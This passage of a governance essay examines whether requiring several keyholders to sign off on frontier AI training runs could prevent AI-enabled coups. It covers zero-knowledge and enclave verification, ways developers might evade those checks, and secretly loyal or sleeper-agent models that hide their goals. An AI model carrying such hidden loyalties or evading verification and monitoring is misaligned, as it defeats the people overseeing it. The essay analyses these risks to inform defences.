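An enclave could instead check small samples of a run on ordinary chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes this for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they cannot inspect. The company divides the model into blocks of layers and hashes the data that passes between them at each step. It gives the customer the hashes during the run, so it cannot change the data later. The customer then picks some layers and steps, and an enclave recalculates them and compares the results.

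*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies a similar idea to training that protects the privacy of the people in the data. An enclave keeps the trusted copy of the weights, recalculates the gradients for a sample of the steps and stops the training if they differ too much from the GPU's. At the end it issues a certificate with the model. Recalculation is much slower in the enclave than on a GPU, so the checks have to be rare. The enclave must also tolerate small rounding differences, so a small amount of cheating could go undetected.

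### How electricity companies can bill without seeing the readings

Electricity suppliers faced a similar problem when they introduced smart meters. A supplier needs detailed readings to charge different prices at different times of day. In *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2010) warned that these readings also reveal a household's schedule and habits.

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) proposed letting the customer's side calculate the bill and prove it correct. The supplier signs the price list, and a tamper-resistant meter signs the readings. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it convinces the supplier that the bill is right without revealing anything else about the readings.

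Jawurek and colleagues' version uses Pedersen commitments, which work like sealed envelopes for numbers. To seal a reading *x*, the meter picks a secret random number *r* and calculates:

C = g^*x* × h^*r*

Here g and h are public values in a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from C to the reading or find a second reading that fits the same C. Suppose a household uses 4 units at night, at 10 pence each, and 6 units during the day, at 30 pence each. The supplier receives the two sealed readings, C₁ and C₂, a bill of 220 pence, and R, which is 10 × *r*₁ + 30 × *r*₂. It then checks that:

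C₁^10 × C₂^30 = g^220 × h^R

A false bill would fail the check. With only two readings, the supplier could still guess a lot from the total, but a real bill covers many more. The method also takes little computation. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) estimates that one processor core could handle the UK's bills in 12 days.

Guarantee processors could seal their FLOP counts in the same way, and the developer could prove that the sum was under 10^26 without revealing any chip's count or the total. This is somewhat harder than proving a simple bill, since prices that change past a threshold need more complex proofs, according to OWASP. The bigger difference is that the developer also has to prove which operations belong to the run, while a household's bill covers everything that passes through its meter.

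### Proving a whole training run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published a blueprint for such a proof. It uses Merkle trees, which hash a large set of items in pairs, then hash the hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, covers everything. The developer can later prove that an item belongs to a set of a billion by supplying about 30 hashes. The protocol works as follows:

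1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's specification, the training data, the starting weights and a list of promises, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The specification itself stays private.
2. An auditor picks training examples at random. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the specification.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results for each layer at every step. Taps on the network separately hash the traffic between servers, so the developer cannot invent hashes for work that never took place.
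4. The auditor picks a step and 4,605 random numbers from one of its results. The developer reruns the calculation and proves that these numbers match the hashes and the specification. If 1 per cent of the numbers in the result were false, the auditor would have only about a 10^-20 chance of missing them all.
5. Every proof includes a running total of the FLOP, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the total passes the promised maximum.

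The final proof is about 200 kilobytes. Apart from the commitments, an auditor could learn only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3, or $2 million to $10 million on a run that costs $100 million. Baker and colleagues had cited an estimated overhead of about 500,000-fold. The new design's overhead is much lower because the developer recalculates on ordinary GPUs and the proof covers only samples of the results.

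Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. GPUs normally add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The slowdown could be much larger where developers split single calculations across the chips in a server. Current methods for making data exchanges between chips repeatable lose 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth. The overhead estimate assumes that someone will write a better method.

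The proofs are also slow. Fully checking one step would take about 2.6 × 10^13 elementary operations of the proof system, or about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs at the speed the blueprint assumes. An auditor could therefore check very few of a run's hundreds of thousands of steps. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of the steps and the auditor checked 20, the chance of picking at least one false step would be 18 per cent.

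Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use. They propose starting with a model of a million weights, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if that failed. Another problem is that chips sometimes make errors on their own. A run of 10 million GPU-hours might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and a cheater could try to disguise deliberate changes as chip errors.

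The blueprint covers only the pretraining of dense models at a single site, not mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V3, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. It presents these as later additions that should not require redesigning the system, but until they are made it would miss much of the work that has recently improved frontier models. It also proves claims only about a declared run, so the keyholders would still have to account for all the other chips.

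### Recalculating at a secure site

Keyholders could also check a sample of the real data at a site that neither side controls alone. With the traffic hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose, an auditor could later pick a hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a confidential facility. A hash protects a file of weights well because nobody could guess its contents. Someone who suspected the wording of a short prompt, however, could hash the guess and compare, unless the device added a secret random number before hashing.

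A developer could also try to smuggle out results in ways that hashes do not record, such as small variations in timing or unused parts of network messages. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on the line to remove these hidden signals. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

At the facility, each side would guard against the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the computers, so that the developer cannot rig the results. The developer would control the outer room, limit what the computers can transmit, block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they leave, and watch the operators' screens. Nuclear inspections set a precedent, since the host country's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout.

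The verifier would rerun random segments of the training and check that the results roughly match the developer's records. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records that pass this test without having done the training, so further checks are needed. Taps between the chips could supply more evidence, but only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. Either would make the model easier to steal.

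### A request for 10^26 FLOP, field by field

Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips reaches the limit of 10^26 FLOP and wants to continue. The request could look like this:

| Field | Example | Use to the keyholders | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | version 7, limit 10^26 | shows which rule applies | nothing about the run |
| Run identifier | hash of the sealed specification | ties the approval to one run | which later requests concern the same run |
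| Developer | company name | shows who is gaining power | that the company has a frontier run under way |
| Count so far | limit reached | shows that approval is due | the run's size, but no exact figure |
| New ceiling | 2 × 10^26 | limits what they are approving | the scale of the planned model |
| Expiry | 90 days | limits how long approval lasts | the rough schedule |
| Kind of training | pretraining | shows which tests apply | part of the developer's strategy |
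| Agreed tests | passed | flags known dangers | one fact about the model's abilities |
| Access plan | who may use the model, and who may change it | shows who would benefit | business or military plans |
| Signature | one for the whole cluster, with a serial number and the keyholders' random number | shows that the request is genuine and new | that approved chips did the work, but not how many |

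The ceiling and the kind of training come from the promises that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers publish. The serial number comes from O'Gara and colleagues' licences. Those licences also require a list of device numbers, but a list of 100,000 would reveal the size of the cluster, so here the chips would sign jointly instead.

Fields that seem harmless alone can reveal more in combination. For example, a developer that requests approval for another 10^26 FLOP in 90 days reveals that it needs at least 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Asking for more time would hide the size of the cluster, but the approval would then last longer than necessary.

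Exact counts would be worse. If the keyholders saw 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP one day and 6.3 × 10^25 the next, they could work out that the developer was using the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s. The example also leaves out the maximum number of training steps, which the blueprint would make public. If the developer promised at most 10^26 FLOP in a million steps, each step would take about 10^20 FLOP. A rival who guessed that each step covered 20 million tokens could use the standard formula to estimate the number of weights:

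10^20 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^7) ≈ 8.3 × 10^11, or about 830 billion

The date of the request also reveals when the run reached the limit. Keyholders could blur this by accepting requests only on fixed days, perhaps once a month, if developers applied early enough.

### When keyholders see too little

Keyholders who received only these ten fields could check the signature and the ceiling, but they would have little reason to refuse. The access plan is a promise that no meter can verify. A developer would challenge any refusal, and the keyholders would have no evidence to defend it. After a few dozen similar requests, they would probably sign as a formality, and a dangerous run would then appear to have been independently approved.

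Even better cryptography can only prove claims that someone has stated precisely. Baker and colleagues caution that a rule about FLOP or a test score may not capture what policymakers want to prevent. Petrie and colleagues note that a claim such as "this model is safe" may be too vague for a chip to check. In such cases they would let the verifier's representative read the detailed records in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and take away only what the representative can remember. An AI agent might one day read the records instead and release only its conclusion.

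Keyholders could start with the short request and ask for more when they need it. Baker and colleagues describe steps for unclear cases that begin with asking for clarification and escalate to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause. If approval takes three of five keyholders, the rules could let any two demand a closer look. Two cannot block a run, but they might find evidence that persuades a third. A single keyholder should probably not have this power, since a rival holding a key could use it to spy. The rules could also pick some requests for inspection at random, so that an inspection would not imply an accusation.

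The developers with the best claim to secrecy may be the ones that most need watching. A leader who planned to use a model against domestic opponents could declare the whole project a military secret. In nuclear non-proliferation, Baker and colleagues note, verifiers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A gate makes the response to a refusal simpler, because the run stays at its limit until enough keyholders sign. At $2 an hour for each chip, a developer with 100,000 idle chips loses about $4.8 million a day. That loss gives the developer a good reason to show the keyholders more, but also to press them to sign without looking.

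## Whether gating training runs reaches the uses of AI that matter for seizing power

Even if keyholders examined every request carefully, they would control only the training of new models. Plotters would use models to seize power, and using a model can take far less computation than training it. Whether a gate on training would hinder a coup therefore depends on which computations the plotters need to run.

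### Three ways AI could help a small group

In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to use it for a coup.

Such AI could replace the soldiers and officials whom even a dictator depends on with a workforce that obeys one person. In one of the study's scenarios, a president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. In another, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Plotters would not need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other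 forces from intervening.

If a company's engineers were all obedient AI systems, its chief executive could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and an army could eventually buy a system that had it. Researchers have already built proof-of-concept models, called sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them.

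A few people could also have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Executives or officials who kept a much stronger model to themselves could use it to hack the army's autonomous weapons, or to design and build their own weapons without employing anyone who might report them.

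A gate set at 10^26 FLOP of training would affect only some of these plans:

| Plan | Computation needed | Effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace officials or soldiers with an existing model | inference, in proportion to the number replaced | none |
| Build a secret loyalty into a new frontier model | a frontier-scale run | reveals the run, but not the loyalty |
| Add a loyalty to an existing model | a small fine-tuning job | none |
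| Get a secret lead with a stronger model | a frontier-scale run, then inference | reveals the run and can stop it |
| Restrict an approved model to a few people | inference | none, unless the approval set conditions |

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The cluster has to achieve:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

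That takes about 30,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Suppose also that the model uses 10^12 weights for each token. By the standard formula, with six operations per weight and token, the developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. Inference takes two operations instead of six, so at the same efficiency the cluster could process:

1.2 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 6 million tokens per second

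Chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating answers than when it is being trained. If they reach only a quarter of the training efficiency, the cluster produces 1.5 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, which is faster than most people read, that is enough to run 150,000 copies of the model at once. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while American workers average about 1,800, so together the copies can work as many hours as 730,000 people.

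The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Copies that reason at length before acting might need 100 tokens per second, which would reduce the number to 15,000. Forethought starts from estimates of the human brain's computation, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which give 120 to 1.2 million copies on this cluster and between a million and ten billion for a leading company in 2030 with perhaps 10^23 FLOP/s. None of these figures measures how well the copies would do a general's or a minister's job.

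Someone plotting to seize power may need only a small part of the cluster. At five copies per chip, 200 H100s could run 1,000 copies of a model, enough for a large staff of strategists, hackers and propagandists. Those 200 chips are a fifth of the rate limit that Seferis and Fist proposed for cloud customers. A gate on training runs would not stop this use, because it involves no training.

### Getting more out of an existing model

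Extra inference can also make up for a lack of training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single attempt. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might have the same ability if it makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. Ansari presents this as a possibility and cites no measurement for it. He also notes that the American, European and British rules with training thresholds impose no duties on inference.

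How well this works depends on whether someone can recognise a good answer. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in a military computer system in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw (1 − 0.99^300). At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 200 chips would finish all 300 in 50 minutes. The plotter can check each result on a copy of the system and discard the failures.

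Nobody can test 300 versions of a plan to win over the generals and keep the best, however. Repeated attempts would also achieve nothing if the model had no chance of success on any of them. Extra inference is therefore likely to help more with hacking and some weapons research than with persuasion or political strategy, so a gate on training would do less to prevent hacking.

### Changing a model's loyalty with a small job

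Fine-tuning is cheaper still. Suppose a plotter fine-tunes the same model on 100 million tokens, for example 10,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each:

6 × 10^12 weights × 10^8 tokens = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

The 200 chips could do this in about two hours. The computation is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and far below the 10^23 FLOP limit on fine-tuning that Scher and colleagues proposed as part of their international ban. The hospital's tumour model takes more than six times as much computation, about 4 × 10^21 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. Any FLOP limit low enough to cover the plotter's run would therefore cover the hospital's too.

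Whether 100 million tokens would be enough is uncertain. Ansari cites experiments in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safety training, so it stopped refusing harmful requests. Planting a hidden loyalty that survives careful testing is probably harder. Forethought suspects that this takes very specific techniques, and that projects using a lot of computation are more likely to produce a loyalty nobody else can detect. But a leader who openly controls an institution may not need a hidden loyalty. He could have the guardrails removed and instruct the model to obey him.

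### What a gate on training could still prevent

The best argument for the gate is that it applies before the model exists, when a plotter still needs a huge facility that outsiders can find and meter. In the example, training takes 30,000 chips for 100 days, and running 1,000 copies takes 200 chips. At one byte per weight, the finished model is a one-terabyte file that fits on a single disk. A plotter who has the file can move it to ungated chips and use it there indefinitely.

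A secret lead is also the danger that the gate addresses most directly. Forethought argues that rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had strong AI, and that the danger grows when one project is far ahead. Such a lead could open quickly. One of the study's authors estimated a 40 per cent chance that, within four months of AI taking over all AI research, better software alone would bring the equivalent of three years of progress at recent rates. A project only four months ahead might then have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2.

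If that project had to ask for signatures, the keyholders would at least know that a stronger model was coming. They could alert other developers and the legislature, or sign only if outside auditors also got access to the model. They could give defenders time as well. Forethought recommends that people securing military and other critical systems use new hacking abilities before anyone else does.

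The gate might also deter people who have not yet decided to seize power. Forethought expects that many would act only if they had a clear opportunity. A chief executive who is gradually acquiring an obedient AI workforce can drop an internal safety rule with few people noticing, but defying the keyholders would be conspicuous. He would also have to do it before he had the new model to help him.

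The keyholders could also make later tampering easier to detect. Forethought suggests hashing a model's weights as soon as training ends and storing the hash in several safe places. If each keyholder kept a copy of the hash, an army that bought the model could check its weights against it. The two-hour fine-tuning job would change the hash, but any legitimate update would too, so someone would have to examine and approve each new version before the army installed it.

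A matching hash would not reveal a loyalty that the developer built in during the approved run. Auditors would need the training data, the code and the model's internals to look for one, as Forethought recommends. The training proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would help, because they would prevent the developer from later showing auditors a cleaned-up version of the data.

All of this depends on the dangerous model not having been trained yet. In April 2025, Forethought judged that all three of its routes needed AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. The gate won't cover models finished before it starts, and as training costs fall, more of the later models will come in under the threshold. But it would burden very few people.

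### Gating inference, fine-tuning or every chip

A gate on inference would require approval when one operator runs AI on a very large scale. This fits Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use, which includes deployment as well as training and counts all the chips one organisation controls, even at scattered sites. The gate would apply to a government replacing hundreds of thousands of officials, or a company running a huge secret weapons programme. If the threshold were 10,000 H100s, however, an operator could run up to 50,000 copies of an AI without approval.

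Nearly every alarm would be false, because the largest users of inference are ordinary chatbot companies. There are few of them, so the keyholders could handle the paperwork, but a refusal or a delay could cut off millions of people. The keyholders could instead grant each company a standing licence to serve a fixed model to the public, but they would have to check who was using it. If a chief executive took 5 per cent of the 30,000-chip cluster for himself, he would have 7,500 copies of the model, and the cluster would still look like a normal service from outside.

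Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already have much of the technology for checking their customers. Ansari used the companies' documents to examine twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. All four companies count the tokens in each request, identify the account and limit how fast it can send requests. Anthropic's limits run from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier to 4,000 for a higher one. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. These are one researcher's ratings, though a second rater checked seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

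The mechanisms work far less well against the company itself, because its executives can raise their own limits and switch off their filters. Closer monitoring would also intrude on the public's privacy. Ansari compares checking individual queries to the surveillance of communications. One mechanism would classify queries by recording which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, but Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from such records.

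A gate on fine-tuning would target loyalties added later, but it would also delay the hospital, the university group and thousands of start-ups. Developers' own staff fine-tune models all the time. If one company started 500 such jobs a day, the keyholders would receive about 15,000 requests a month from it. Forethought suggests logging every fine-tuning job inside a frontier developer, or testing each model automatically afterwards, but warns that the fine-tuning could teach a model to pass the tests. Logging seems more practical than requiring signatures, as long as the plotter doesn't control the log.

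A gate on every advanced chip would cover training, fine-tuning and inference. Ansari argues that the hardware becomes more important as developers substitute inference for training, because both run on the same chips. Nobody would have to classify workloads, but all permitted work would depend on the keyholders, as in Buterin's all-or-nothing scheme. Models small enough to run on consumer devices would still not be covered if the gate exempted those devices.

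Developers could also restrict the model instead of the activity. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could encrypt a frontier model's weights so that only chips with built-in verification features could decrypt them. The verifier might then be able to confirm that all uses of the model were known, including small ones. If the keyholders controlled decryption, even running the 1,000 copies on 200 chips would require their approval. The hospital could still fine-tune an openly published model without approval.

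This looks like the most precise of the alternatives, but it needs secure chips that do not yet exist, and a developer who kept one unencrypted copy would defeat it. It also couldn't cover models that developers publish for anyone to download. The options compare as follows:

| What needs signatures | Plans it would reach | False alarms | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | a secret lead from a new model | few | almost none |
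| Inference on more than 10,000 chips | mass replacement of staff, large weapons programmes | nearly every large AI service | a refusal could cut off millions |
| All fine-tuning | loyalties added to existing models | nearly every request | hospitals, universities and start-ups wait |
| All use of advanced chips | any plan that uses those chips | every permitted job | everyone depends on the keyholders |
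| Decryption of listed frontier models | any use of those models, large or small | few, if regular services have standing licences | only users of those models |

### Governments that exempt themselves

Heads of state and military officials, two of the three kinds of plotter Forethought considers likely, work for governments, which often exempt their own security work from regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a law requiring multi-party authorization had a similar exemption, a president's secret project could train without authorization while every private developer had to wait for it. Given how much progress Forethought thinks could happen in four months, a delay of that length could leave private developers far behind the president, which could make a gate with this exemption worse than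 no gate.

Even without an exemption, the gate would be hard to enforce against a state. Ansari rated seventeen of his twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs its own AI service, and the other three only partly effective. Those three are attestation by secure enclaves, cryptographic signing of a model's actions, and rate limits. Most of the seventeen rely on a cooperative company, but a state can run the model on its own servers.

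Governments have shared a secret military project with outsiders at least once, although they will argue that they cannot. Under the Quebec Agreement, a joint committee of American, British and Canadian members managed the development of nuclear weapons during the Second World War, and Forethought cites it as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. The keyholders for a secret government run could include legislators from all the major parties, who Forethought says should receive sensitive information about AI projects anyway. More people would know the secret, but all of them could already have security clearance.

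An army could also require several people to approve orders to any large group of autonomous weapons, as Forethought proposes, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, each officer could command only a small group, so that a general would need the cooperation of many human subordinates. Either rule would apply to any model, whatever its size or age, but would have to be built into the weapons because a gate on training could not enforce it.

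### When the keyholders are the danger

The gate would itself give a small group power over a technology that everyone wants. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. They propose four guardrails:

- technology that protects confidential information, so that verifiers learn whether a developer complied and little else;
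- a scope limited to large-scale computing;
- thorough vetting of network taps and sensors, with limits on what these devices can do;
- caution with any verification tool that can also enforce a rule, for example by requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

The limited scope protects the hospital but would also exempt the plotter with 200 chips, a gap that Baker and colleagues accept. The last guardrail applies most directly to a gate, because a gate verifies compliance with a rule by blocking violations. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspections work differently: the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply and refers apparent violations to other governments, which decide what to do. A gate could divide the work in the same way, with one body reading the meters and another holding the keys, so that no single body could both invent a violation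 and punish it.

These guardrails protect developers better against spying than against an abusive veto. A leader who already has the strongest model doesn't need approval to use it, because the gate doesn't cover inference. He only needs the keyholders to refuse his rivals' training runs. If a run requires signatures from three of five keyholders, he would have to control three of them to block it. He would need only two if it requires four signatures, and one if it requires all five.

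Requiring unanimous approval lets one captured keyholder preserve the leader's advantage by vetoing its rivals' runs, even though the rule seems the safest protection against a reckless run. Honest keyholders could also preserve that advantage. If they refused all new runs for a year over safety concerns, the leader would keep the best model, and its rivals could not catch up by training a larger one. Keyholders who stop training for everyone would therefore need some control over how the leading developer uses its model, or a way to give its rivals access to it.

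The choice of keyholders matters at least as much as their number, but Baker and colleagues do not consider which organisations should run a verification system. Candidates could come from the legislature, independent auditors and allied governments, which Forethought wants to involve in overseeing AI projects. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss would in effect be one keyholder. Fixed terms and separate appointing bodies would make keyholders harder to capture, though a determined leader might still remove these protections.

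Someone with exclusive access to an AI that far surpasses human hackers might also steal the signing keys of three keyholders and approve his own run. Forethought recommends that the organisations overseeing an AI developer be among the first to use new hacking capabilities to strengthen their systems. Keyholders would need to do this before the developer could use the same model against them.
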